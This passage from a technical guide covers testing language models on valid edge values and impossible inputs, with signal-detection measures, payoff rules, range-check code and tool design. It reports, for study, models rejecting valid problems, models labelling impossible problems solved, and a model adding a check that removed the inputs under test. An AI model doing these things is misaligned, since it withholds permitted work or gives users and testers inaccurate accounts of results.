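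A single run is therefore weak evidence of how Opus 5 treats a particular disk, and repeating it would help. Twenty runs of the porosity-1.000 item without a false alarm would put the upper limit on the false-alarm rate at 16% for that item in that wording. To make a claim about valid edge inputs in general, the tester needs more such inputs, and the safe choice for n is the number of different problems.

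### Sensitivity and criterion

GPT-6-Luna gave the right verdict on 49 of the 76 beams and disks, rejecting 29 impossible ones and accepting 20 valid ones. Opus 5 was right on 48, rejecting 10 impossible ones and accepting 38 valid ones. Their overall scores are almost the same, but Luna rejected far more of both the impossible and the valid ones.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pair of models. On a test of deciding when to call a software tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

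Signal detection theory separates these two kinds of behaviour. It assumes that every problem gives the model some evidence that the problem is impossible. The amount varies, but impossible problems tend to give more. The model rejects a problem when the evidence passes a threshold.

The sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average evidence from valid problems and the average from impossible ones, measured in standard deviations. A model with a d′ of 0 cannot distinguish valid problems from impossible ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A positive c means the model is biased against rejecting problems, and a negative c means it is biased toward rejecting them.

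The tester can calculate both from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of impossible inputs that the model rejects, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of valid inputs that it rejects. (Textbooks use "correct rejection" for something else, a valid input that the model rightly lets through.)

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A share of 0.5 gives 0, 0.84 gives about 1, and 0.16 gives about −1. A share of 0 gives minus infinity and a share of 1 gives plus infinity, so a model with no false alarms needs a correction. The usual one is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) uses this correction for harm refusals, and it works the same way here.

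| | GPT-6-Luna | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible problems rejected | 29 of 38 | 10 of 38 |
| Valid problems rejected | 18 of 38 | 0 of 38 |
| H after correction | 29.5 ÷ 39 = 0.756 | 10.5 ÷ 39 = 0.269 |
| F after correction | 18.5 ÷ 39 = 0.474 | 0.5 ÷ 39 = 0.013 |
| z(H) | 0.695 | −0.615 |
| z(F) | −0.064 | −2.232 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.76 | 1.62 |
| Criterion, c | −0.32 | 1.42 |

Luna rejects almost three times as many impossible problems as Opus 5, but it is worse at telling them from valid ones. If each model were given one valid and one impossible problem and asked which was which, then under the theory's assumptions Luna would choose correctly about 70% of the time and Opus 5 about 87%. These figures are the AUC from the section on writing test items, applied here to the model's evidence instead of a number in the problem.

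### Why the ranking of the two models is uncertain

Opus 5's d′ depends heavily on the 0.5 that the tester added to its false-alarm count of zero. With one false alarm, its d′ would be 1.15. If its true false-alarm rate were at the upper limit of 9%, its d′ would be about 0.7, slightly below Luna's. Luna's d′ is also a rough estimate, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.2 to 1.3.

When a model makes no mistakes, the correction alone determines its d′. Opus 5.5 was right on all 76 problems in the main set, which gives a d′ of 4.5. It was also right on all 140 problems when the set included extra ones closer to the limit, and its d′ rose to 4.9 only because the test was longer.

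The ranking also reverses if the tester looks at the beams alone.

| | d′, beams | d′, disks | d′, both | c, beams | c, disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.83 | 1.03 | 0.76 | −1.05 | 0.38 |
| Opus 5 | 0.52 | 1.94 | 1.62 | 1.72 | 0.97 |

Luna's combined d′ is lower than its d′ on either kind of problem because it used very different thresholds for the two, rejecting 15 of the 20 valid beams but only 3 of the 18 valid disks. Combining the counts makes this difference in threshold look like confusion between valid and impossible problems. A tester should calculate d′ for each kind of problem before combining anything.

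The formulas also assume that the evidence has the same spread for valid and impossible problems. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this assumption on 168,000 trials in which three models judged facts. If the spreads are equal, a plot of z(H) against z(F) at different thresholds has a slope of 1, but Cacioli found slopes from 0.52 to 0.84.

Unequal spreads matter most when two models have very different thresholds, as Luna and Opus 5 do. If the slope for beams and disks were 0.7, a model with fixed ability would have a d′ about 0.65 higher at Opus 5's false-alarm rate than at Luna's. That is three-quarters of the difference in d′ between the two models, so much of Opus 5's apparent advantage could come from its higher threshold for rejecting inputs.

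Luna's stated reasons for rejecting problems also cast doubt on its figures. Only 6 of its 29 rejections of impossible problems named the violation, according to Yang and Wang's text rule, which may miss some. Under the earlier reply classes, declining a problem because it is hard counts as no answer. If the tester counts only rejections that name the violation, Luna has 6 hits and no false alarms, which gives a d′ of 1.26 and a criterion of 1.6. Luna then seems even more reluctant to reject problems than Opus 5, although it seemed too ready to reject them when all its rejections counted.

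### Comparing scores from different tests

Dong and colleagues warn against comparing criteria across tests, because a criterion calculated from yes-or-no labels depends on the mix of examples in the test. Their warning applies to comparing Opus 5's criterion of 1.42 on beams and disks with its criterion on porosity items. Fable 5.1's results show how much the mix can affect such measures. In one test, it rejected 4 of the 8 beams loaded at most 1% past collapse and 11 of the 12 loaded at least 3% past it, with no false alarms. Its d′ is 2.0 when calculated from the small violations and 3.2 from the large ones.

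Dong and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring every question on a fixed scale. Each question asks whether a tool would help in a situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and the score is how much closer the tool brings the room to normal. They plot how often the model answers yes at each score. The steepness of the curve measures sensitivity, and the score at which the model answers yes half the time measures the criterion.

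The scale could be the signed margin for beams and the distance from 1 for porosity. However, the models in Dong and colleagues' test responded to the score's sign and hardly at all to its size. A porosity test might likewise produce a sudden step at 1 instead of a smooth curve, which would make the steepness hard to estimate.

d′ also depends on what the model is asked to do. Yang and Wang tested Opus 5 on 40 impossible and 40 valid new designs. It rejected 19 of the impossible designs when asked for a full answer, and all 40 when asked only whether the load or speed was possible. It raised no false alarms either way, so its d′ was 2.2 for the full answer and 4.5 for the feasibility question. A low d′ therefore does not prove that the model cannot recognise an impossible design.

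### Instructions mostly move the criterion

Gupta and Tanwisuth measured how the system prompt (the developer's instructions that come before the user's request) changed harm refusals in 13 models. They gave the models the same requests under prompts with eight different priorities. The average criterion was 0.30 under prompts that emphasised refusing and 0.55 under prompts that emphasised answering, and it was lower under the refusing prompts in all 13 models.

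Sensitivity also varied, from 2.46 with the answering prompts to 2.25 with prompts that told models to answer only when the evidence supported it. That difference is nearly as large as the one in the criterion, but the direction of such differences varied by model. More detailed prompts, which named conditions for acting and a default for uncertain cases, had a clearer effect. They lowered the criterion from 0.51 to 0.36 and hardly changed sensitivity (2.36 and 2.41).

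A tester can check whether signal detection theory fits the porosity results by stating in the prompt what share of the items are impossible. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses similar statements in a task where models judge whether a text is by a human or an AI. Some of its prompts state that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts are by AI. If the theory fits, such a statement should change how readily the model says "AI" without changing d′, which measures how well it tells the texts apart. If d′ also changed a lot in the porosity test, the tester would have reason to doubt that the model simply compares evidence with a threshold.

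### When an answer is worth the risk

How readily a model ought to reject depends on what its mistakes cost. Yang and Wang told eight models that a correct answer would earn 1 point, a wrong answer would lose 9 and "cannot solve" would score 0. If the chance that an answer is correct is p, the expected score for answering is:

p − 9 × (1 − p) = 10p − 9

This is above zero only when p is above 0.9, so the model should answer when it is more than 90% sure. For a threshold of t, the penalty has to be t ÷ (1 − t) points. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 99 gives 99%.

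This scoring rule helped some models. Opus 4.8 went from rejecting 5 of 18 impossible disks to all 18, and Opus 5 went from 9 to 18, with no false alarms on disks in either case. The improvement for Opus 5 would be very unlikely by chance if it were the only comparison (P = 0.004). But Yang and Wang made 40 comparisons, enough that some are likely to look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the improvement was significant for Opus 4.8 (P = 0.0095) but not for Opus 5 (P = 0.14).

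Haiku 5.5, by contrast, rejected 18 of the 20 impossible beams, up from 7 under the ordinary prompt, but it also wrongly rejected 16 of the 20 valid ones, up from 0. Its d′ fell from 1.6 to 0.4. That fall is only a rough guide because ten of the impossible beams had received no answer under the ordinary prompt, but the increase in false alarms is clear.

Yang and Wang calculated, however, that Haiku's score on the beams under the stated rule rose from −49 to 1. The rule does not penalize false alarms, so a model that declined every beam without reading it would score 0. Under the ordinary prompt, seven of the eight models scored below 0 on the beams. Opus 5 solved all 20 valid beams and accepted 19 impossible ones, for a score of 20 − 171 = −151.

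A tester who cares about false alarms needs a scoring rule that penalises them. Suppose a correct rejection also earns 1 point and a false alarm loses 1. If the problem has probability q of being impossible and the model never makes arithmetic errors, answering earns 1 − 10q on average and rejecting earns 2q − 1. Answering is better when q is below one-sixth (about 17%). Under Yang and Wang's rule, the same model should stop answering once q reaches 10%.

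### Why most rejections can be wrong

Half of the beams and disks in Yang and Wang's test were impossible. Real data usually contain far fewer impossible values, which changes how much the user can infer from a rejection.

Suppose 5% of the problems that users send are impossible and the model rejects 95% of those. Suppose it also rejects 20.85% of valid problems, the average false-alarm rate that Liu and colleagues report for experimental plans. Out of 10,000 problems:

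- 500 are impossible, and the model rejects 475 of them.
- 9,500 are valid, and the model rejects 1,981 of them.

Only 475 of the 2,456 rejections are correct, or 19%. About four out of five rejected problems were fine.

The 95% detection rate is hypothetical and generous, since the best setting in Liu and colleagues' test caught 83.8% of the fatal violations. Their false-alarm rate is uncertain, as the previous section explained. The table therefore shows how the share of rejections that are correct changes with the false-alarm rate and the share of impossible problems, with detection fixed at 95%.

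| False-alarm rate | Half the problems impossible | 5% impossible | 1% impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.85% | 82% | 19% | 4% |
| 9.2% | 91% | 35% | 9% |
| 1% | 99% | 83% | 49% |

The middle row uses the upper limit on the false-alarm rate for a model with no false alarms in 38 problems. Such a model could still be wrong in about two-thirds of its rejections in use. If 5% of problems are impossible, the false-alarm rate must be 5% or lower for at least half of the rejections to be correct. Showing that a model's rate is that low requires a test of 73 valid problems with no false alarms.

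### Compute, flag, ask or refuse at a porosity of 1.0

When a user enters a porosity of 1.0, the value may be right, or the user may have meant 1 per cent or mistyped a different number. Let e be the chance of such an error. The best reply depends on e and on how bad each outcome is. The penalties below are invented, and a penalty of 1 equals the trouble of answering one question.

If the model computes without comment and the value was wrong, the user gets a wrong answer, which carries a penalty of 10. The expected penalty for computing without comment is therefore 10e, where e is the probability that the value was wrong. Asking always carries a penalty of 1, so it is better when e is above 10%.

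The model can also compute an answer and state how it interpreted the input, as in "taking 1.0 as a fraction, so the whole volume is pore space". A user who meant 1 per cent will probably notice and correct the value. If this reduces the harm of an error from 10 to 2, asking is better only when e is above 50%.

Remarks also take time to read. If each one counts as a loss of 0.1, the model should compute without comment when e is below about 1%, compute and state how it read the input when e is between 1% and 45%, and ask when e is higher. It should therefore compute for a one-litre space inside an open fracture, with or without a remark, but ask about a sandstone core with "porosity 1.0", because a missing per cent sign is by far the most likely explanation.

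The case for asking is much stronger when one error affects many values. In a table of 200 porosities, a mistake about units usually affects the whole column. If one wrong result is 10 times as bad as having to answer a question, 200 wrong results are 2,000 times as bad, so a single question about the column is worthwhile if the chance of error is above 0.05%. Asking about every row would take 200 questions and add almost nothing.

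Rejecting a porosity of 1.0 is never the best reply in this comparison. The user has to work out which value caused the rejection and send the problem again, which takes more effort than answering a question. Rejection is also no more cautious than a question, since both prevent a wrong answer, and a question lets the user confirm that the value is correct.

### When only software reads the reply

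Stating the reading helps only if someone sees it. Suppose a user who notices the problem loses 1 unit correcting it, and a user who misses it loses 10. The average loss is 2 if users notice eight times out of nine, and 5.5 if they notice half the time. In the second case, asking is better once e is above 18%. Software that reads only the status never detects the problem, so the loss goes back up to 10.

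Such remarks do get lost. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 74 impossible problems in Yang and Wang's main set and labelled them solved. Of those replies, 27, all from the two Opus models, included either a statement that the value was past the limit or a limit below that value.

A program that reads only the status usually cannot answer a question, so the model must either compute or stop. If having a person look into a stopped job costs 3, stopping is better when the chance of error is above 30%. Stopping is therefore better for a porosity of 1.1, which is certain to be an error. It would also be better for a porosity of 1.0 in a sandstone, but not for a porosity of 1.0 in a fracture when the input field accepts only fractions.

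The argument for stopping is weaker if the model raises many false alarms. If four out of five stopped jobs turn out to be fine, staff may start approving them without looking and let the real errors through. A separate status such as "solved, units assumed" would let the software set aside doubtful results without stopping the job, if someone has programmed it to.

### Calibration is a different question

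Using the payoff thresholds requires an accurate estimate of how likely the model is to be right. A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 90% of answers given a 90% probability are correct. Calibration is separate from both sensitivity and the criterion.

If 5% of porosity problems are impossible, a model that assigns every problem a 5% chance of being impossible is perfectly calibrated. Its d′ is 0, though, because it assigns the same probability to a valid porosity of 0.2 and an impossible one of 1.1. Another model that assigns 60% to every impossible problem and 40% to every valid one separates them perfectly but is badly calibrated. A developer could fix the second model's calibration by converting 60% to 100% and 40% to 0%, but no conversion could make the first model's probabilities separate valid problems from impossible ones.

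Cacioli similarly criticises Expected Calibration Error, a common measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy, for mixing the ability to tell right from wrong answers with a general tendency towards confidence or caution. Liu and colleagues use "calibration" differently, to mean how well a model sorts plans into valid, minor and fatal, which is closer to a combination of sensitivity and criterion.

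Agreement between repeated answers can stand in for a stated probability, but it also needs checking. Liu and colleagues asked for three verdicts on each of 683 plans. When all three agreed, the verdict was right 79.7% of the time; otherwise, the majority verdict was right 45.7% of the time. But under a rule of +1 for a right answer and −9 for a wrong one, even the unanimous verdicts would lose about one point each on average, because breaking even requires 90% accuracy.

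### What edge tests cannot show about harm refusals

A low false-alarm rate on edge values is not evidence that a model rarely refuses harmless requests about dangerous topics. The model could judge validity well but danger poorly, or apply a different threshold to each.

The published figures are not enough to tell whether the two go together. Gupta and Tanwisuth's average d′ of about 2.4 for harm refusals can't be compared with the values for beams and disks, because it depends on how hard their requests were. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra appear in both studies, and neither raised a false alarm on the 38 valid beams and disks. But Gupta and Tanwisuth tested each model on only 28 to 30 requests. If about half of those were safe, a model that refused none of the safe ones could still have a true refusal rate of 20% on safe requests.

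The two studies also treat clarifying questions differently. Gupta and Tanwisuth count them as non-refusals when calculating d′, along with full answers and offers of safer help. A language model classified roughly a third of the replies in their experiment as clarifications, but a human rater agreed with the final labels on only 72 of 105 replies. In a porosity test, a question about an impossible value can be an acceptable reply, so a tester who counted it as a non-rejection would record a miss even though the model had flagged the problem.

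A tester can measure whether safety instructions affect how a model handles edge values by running the same valid porosity items with and without a system prompt that emphasises refusing unsafe requests. If false alarms increase at 1.000 but not at 0.200, the instructions have made the model more likely to reject unusual numbers. If they increase equally at both values, the model has become less likely to answer in general.

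## Range checks in tools and generated code

A model can correctly treat a porosity of 1.0 as valid and still return an error, because many models pass their calculations to other programs. A model may supply inputs to an existing tool, such as a flow simulator, or write and run a short program. In either case, the code can wrongly reject the value.

Suppose a user asks for the pore space in one litre of open fracture, with a porosity of 1.0. The tool's description may allow only porosities below 1. The model's script for preparing the input may filter out the value because it looks unphysical. The tool's calculation may also fail if its formula divides by zero at 1. The user gets no answer in any of these cases, and the reply may not show which one occurred.

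### Strict and inclusive bounds

The typical fault is easy to overlook:

```python
if not 0 < porosity < 1:
    raise ValueError("porosity must be between 0 and 1")
```

Most people would describe porosity as "between 0 and 1", but the phrase leaves open whether 0 and 1 themselves count. This code excludes both, so it rejects solid glass as well as the open fracture. The correct check needs two more equals signs:

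```python
if not 0 <= porosity <= 1:
    raise ValueError("porosity must be from 0 to 1, inclusive")
```

A programmer could instead test for out-of-range values with `porosity < 0 or porosity > 1`. That version accepts NaN ("not a number"), which many programs use for missing data, because any such comparison with NaN is false. The corrected check above rejects NaN for the same reason.

Code can also overwrite a porosity of 0 without a range check. Programmers sometimes write `porosity = given_value or 0.2` to supply a default when the user has not given a porosity. Python treats 0 as false, so this line also replaces a stated porosity of 0 with 0.2. A solid one-litre block then appears to contain 200 ml of pore space, with no warning in the output.

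Tools often declare their ranges in JSON Schema, a standard format for describing data, and the model sees the declaration when it decides what to send. The JSON Schema specification has two keywords for a lower limit. `"minimum": 0` allows 0 and anything above it, while `"exclusiveMinimum": 0` allows only values above 0. `maximum` and `exclusiveMaximum` work the same way at the top of the range. The correct declaration for porosity is:

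```json
"porosity": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 1}
```

In draft 4 of JSON Schema, `exclusiveMinimum` was a boolean that controlled whether the value of `minimum` was itself allowed. Since draft 6, it has been a number that sets an exclusive lower bound, so a tester who finds the keyword in an old tool should check which draft the tool follows.

A strict declaration does not always produce an error. A model given a tool that only accepts values below 1 might send 0.999 instead of 1, and the tool would return 999 ml. That answer would fail the sample suite's tolerance of 0.01 ml.

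Even a correct range check cannot distinguish a 1.0 that means 100 per cent from one that means 1 per cent with the sign left off, so the declaration should state the unit as well as the limits.

### Rounding at the edge

Computers usually store decimal fractions in binary, and 0.1 has no exact binary form. A program that starts at 0 and adds 0.1 ten times gets 0.9999999999999999. If it calculates the porosity of an open fracture by adding ten slices, each contributing 0.1, a test for a total of exactly 1 fails. The strict check above would accept this slightly wrong porosity but reject the correct value of 1.0.

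Rounding can also push a value outside the range. Starting at 0.3 and subtracting 0.1 three times gives about −2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ instead of 0. If the number is the water saturation of a drying core, even the inclusive check rejects it as negative.

The check therefore needs a stated tolerance, large enough to cover rounding errors but too small to let through a genuinely impossible value. A tolerance of 10⁻⁹ is millions of times larger than these errors and a million times smaller than 0.001, the smallest violation in the sample suite. The table shows how four checks treat a porosity or saturation x.

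| Check | −0.001 | −2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0 | 1.000 | 1.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 < x < 1 | Rejects | Rejects (wrong) | Rejects (wrong) | Rejects (wrong) | Rejects |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | Rejects | Rejects (wrong) | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| −10⁻⁹ ≤ x ≤ 1 + 10⁻⁹ | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| −0.01 ≤ x ≤ 1.01 | Accepts (wrong) | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts (wrong) |

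As in grading, the tolerance near 0 has to be a fixed amount rather than a percentage. Python's `math.isclose` uses a relative tolerance by default, so it does not treat −2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ as close to 0 unless the programmer also sets an absolute tolerance.

Once the check accepts a tiny negative value, the program should set it to exactly 0 before using it. A negative saturation raised to the power 3.5, for example, has no real value. Setting the value to 0 is harmless because the change is no larger than the stated tolerance, whereas changing a porosity of 1.1 to 1 would silently repair an invalid input.

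A tool that accepts raw readings should have a separate field for them, because measurement error can put a reading outside the valid range. For example, widening the porosity range to accept a helium instrument's reading of −0.002 would also let a user enter −0.002 as a core's actual porosity.

### When the model writes the check

A model that writes code may add a range check that nobody asked for. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a case involving Android device drivers. Its system, Evident, uses a language model to write a small program that sets up part of a driver. A conventional analysis tool then checks whether any input could trigger a suspected bug. The inputs have to cover every value their type allows, including values no ordinary user would enter.

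In one such program, the model correctly allowed an index to take any value, but it then added a line that ended the program before the driver code started if the index was too large. This removed the out-of-range values under test, so the analysis could have found no fault in a driver that mishandled them.

Evident checks whether the model's program removes input values by comparing the input's range just after the program sets it with the range just before the driver code begins. The program removed any values missing from the second range. Limits inside the driver do not count, because they are part of the code under test.

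With this and other safeguards, Evident dismissed between 78 and 102 of 160 false warnings, depending on the model, and none of the 40 confirmed bugs. Methods that left the final decision to GPT-5.5 dismissed more of the false warnings but also dismissed 11 to 18 of the confirmed bugs. The added index check is a single example, so it does not show how often models add such checks.

The tester can make the same comparison for porosity by running the seven values from −0.001 to 1.001 through the model's script and recording which ones reach the tool. If only 0.001, 0.200 and 0.999 reach it, the script contains a strict check. If 0 and 1.000 do too, the script has handled the valid values correctly, but it has removed both impossible ones, so the tool's own check remains untested.

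Another bug from the same study shows why a test needs impossible values at both ends of the range. A driver rejected counts above 16 but had no lower limit. A count of −4,294,967,279 passed the check and became 17 when the program stored it in a smaller number format, which let the program write past the end of a 16-item list. Human reviewers and an earlier filter based on language models had both missed the bug.

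### When the model writes the tests

Unit tests, short programs that each check one function, should reveal a wrong bound if they use the right values. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined 14,320 tests that four language models wrote for 895 complex Java functions. About 72% of the tests ran and were usable.

For each function, the researchers listed the edge values that its tests should include. These were zero and a negative value for a number, an empty value for a list or piece of text, and null (Java's marker for no value) for an argument that can be absent. If the code compares an argument with a fixed number, as in `x < 5`, the tests should also include values below, at and above that number.

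When a function took a true-or-false argument, the tests included both values about 93% of the time. They included null in only 34.8% of the cases where it applied, a negative number in 23.8% and an empty value in 38.8%. For zero, the share ranged from 42% to 81% depending on the model and the prompting method. These figures may be too low, because the researchers' software could not determine the value of 29.3% of the arguments. The researchers also counted a negative test as applicable to every numeric argument, even if the function would never receive a negative number.

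When GPT-5.4 was simply asked to write tests, they included the exact value of a limit written in the code half the time. This rose to 95% when the model was told to plan its tests first, and to 100% when it was also told which deliberately planted faults its tests had missed.

This method could still miss a wrong porosity bound. If a function only multiplies volume by porosity, the number 1 never appears in the code, so the method does not require a test at that value. Shi and colleagues also treat the existing code as correct, because their aim is to detect later changes to it. If the code contains the strict check and a model writes a test that expects 1,000 ml at a porosity of 1.0, their method would count the test as wrong even though it is right. A tester who wants to find wrong bounds has to take the expected answers from the definition of porosity instead of from the code.

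Tests for impossible values should also check why the program stopped. The model-written tests detected a changed return value 84.2% of the time but a changed error type only 62.5% of the time. Some accepted any error. A test like that would pass at a porosity of 1.1 even if the program had crashed because of a missing file.

### Counting the bounds that tests reach

A tester can measure how many of a tool's limits the tests have tried. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes this measure for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using tools:

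boundary coverage = tool boundaries tested ÷ all tool boundaries

A tool might accept porosity from 0 to 1, water saturation from 0 to 1, and temperature from 0 to 150 °C. If its tests have used porosities of 0 and 1 and a saturation of 1, they have reached three of six boundaries, or 50%, counting each end of each range separately.

Bhardwaj's definition, however, treats the minimum and maximum of one input as a single boundary, which would make three boundaries here. If a test at either end is enough, the tests have covered two of the three, or 67%, even though no test has used a saturation of 0. Counting the ends separately is safer, and the tester should report which method was used.

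The definition also accepts values "near" a boundary, within a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, a test at 0.999 would count as reaching 1 but would not reveal a strict check (< 1 instead of ≤ 1). For porosity, the tolerance should be no larger than the rounding tolerance.

The tester also needs to know where the limits came from. If a tool wrongly declares that porosity runs from 0.05 to 0.40, a tester can reach full coverage by testing those two values and never try 0 or 1. Coverage only records that a value reached the tool, so a tool that returns the wrong volume at 1.0 gets the same coverage score as one that returns the right volume.

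### Keeping "possible" apart from "as requested"

*Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) presents a system that sets up simulations of underground carbon dioxide storage from a written description. Claude Sonnet 4.6 interprets the description and writes parts of the input for GEOS, an open-source simulator of underground flow and rock deformation. Ordinary code calculates the rest of the input and checks it.

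The system checks the input in two ways before the simulation starts. Admissibility checks test whether the values are physically possible and fit together, and input-fidelity checks test whether they match the request. The system never silently replaces a requested value with an allowed one. If a value fails either kind of check, the system corrects it only where a fixed rule specifies the change, and otherwise keeps the input for a person to review.

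Neither the admissibility check nor the comparison with the user's request is enough by itself. If the user requests a porosity of 1.0 and the model enters 0.2, the value is admissible, so only the comparison detects the error. The same is true if the user requests 1.1, which is impossible, and the model changes it to 1.0. But if the model copies 1.1, the input matches the request, and only the admissibility check detects the problem.

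GEOS itself does not reliably catch impossible values. Taverniers and colleagues switched off the checks that run before a simulation and introduced seven errors, one at a time. Four stopped the simulator at the start. With a porosity of 1.8, the simulation ran to the end, and only a check on the results caught the problem. The simulations with the other two errors, a negative density for the solid rock and a sealing layer with the permeability of the storage zone, also ran to the end and passed the checks on the results.

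In a separate test, the researchers fed numbers directly to the functions that check results. The functions detected all 15 violations, including a saturation above 1 and saturations that did not add up to 1. They raised no false alarms in 14 checks on the unmodified numbers, but all 14 used the same valid set, so this is weak evidence about valid edge values in general. Taverniers and colleagues caution that the test did not cover the step that extracts the numbers from the simulation files.

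The full simulations provide some better evidence because they used such values. One problem began with rock whose pores held 100% brine, and the system accepted all ten simulations of it when every preparation step was switched on. Another used a porosity of 1 for the space inside faults, and the system accepted that simulation too. A rule requiring values strictly between 0 and 1 would have rejected both.

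A fidelity check can be too loose to catch a change to an edge value. The system's permeability check passes if at least one value in the input is within a factor of 12 of the requested value. This catches most unit errors, as intended, but a similar rule for porosity would let 1.0 become 0.1. It also wouldn't work at 0, where the ratio is undefined.

Taverniers and colleagues also tried using a language model as an extra reviewer. They gave it 12 valid inputs and 12 that contradicted the request in ways their coded checks did not cover. It found all 12 contradictions but approved only one valid input and sent the other 11 to a person. The standard set in advance required it to approve at least 11, so the researchers left it out of their main tests. Code can check a fixed limit such as 0 to 1 without this problem, but somebody has to write a rule for every kind of error it should catch.

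### Giving the tool a way to decline

A tool may receive a valid input that its method cannot handle. *EarthVerse* (Cui, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on investigations of natural disasters. In one experiment, GPT-5.5 had to use a particular scientific library or programming environment. One of these, pyextremes, estimates how often extreme events occur and needs a long, consistent record, which many of the disasters' data files did not contain. The agent sometimes forced the data into the method anyway. Its average score was 6.88 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than when it could choose from a set of suggested tools.

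The comparison used only a subset of the tasks, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But the failure is easy to recognise, since the software ran without errors and produced a precise number that the data could not support. Cui and colleagues conclude that a scientific tool needs "an explicit refusal path", with stated conditions such as a minimum record length. They also want training to give agents credit for justified refusals.

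A permeability tool based on the Kozeny–Carman equation could handle a porosity of 1.0 separately from invalid values. If it returns only "error", the model may try again with 0.99 and report the result, 54d² (where d is the grain diameter), as though it described an open fracture. A better message would be "porosity 1.0 is valid, but this equation needs grains; use a fracture-flow method". At 1.1, the tool should reply that the porosity is invalid. The two cases need different status codes so that a program can tell them apart.

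The refusal should cover only the quantity that the method cannot calculate. A tool that also reports pore volume should still return 1,000 ml for one litre at a porosity of 1.0.

### What to repair first

When a valid edge item fails, the tester should look for the cause in this order:

1. **The specification.** Confirm the expected answer, the unit and whether the limits are included. If the document only requires a value "between 0 and 1", settle that before changing any code.
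2. **The range check.** Send the value to the tool directly, without the model. If the tool rejects 1.0, correct its declared range, its code or its solver. If it accepts 1.0, look for a check in any script that the model wrote.
3. **The prompt.** Try the second wording of the item, and remove any warning that the problem may be flawed. It also helps to ask separately whether the stated condition can exist. If the model answers yes but still declines the full problem, the instructions are a likely cause.
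4. **The model.** Change its settings, retrain it or replace it only if the first three steps have not solved the problem.

The specification comes first because the other three depend on it, and the model comes last because changing it can alter the replies to every other item. If the tool is at fault, rewording the prompt may just lead the model to send 0.999.

Each repair should be as small as possible. While developing their system, Taverniers and colleagues found that regenerating a whole input file to clear some warnings had also deleted the event that drove the simulation. GEOS then exited without simulating anything.

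After each repair, the tester should rerun both the valid and the impossible items. Deleting the upper limit from a range check fixes the false alarm at 1.0 but lets in 1.1. Repairs to prompts carry a similar risk. In Liu and colleagues' test, adding a rule-check report reduced the average false-alarm rate, but the models missed more fatal flaws.

Items that go through the model need repeated runs, and Bhardwaj suggests three verdicts for them. A repair passes if the whole confidence interval for the success rate is at or above the required rate, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is otherwise inconclusive. If the required rate is 85%, 45 correct replies out of 50 is inconclusive, while 180 out of 200 is a pass.
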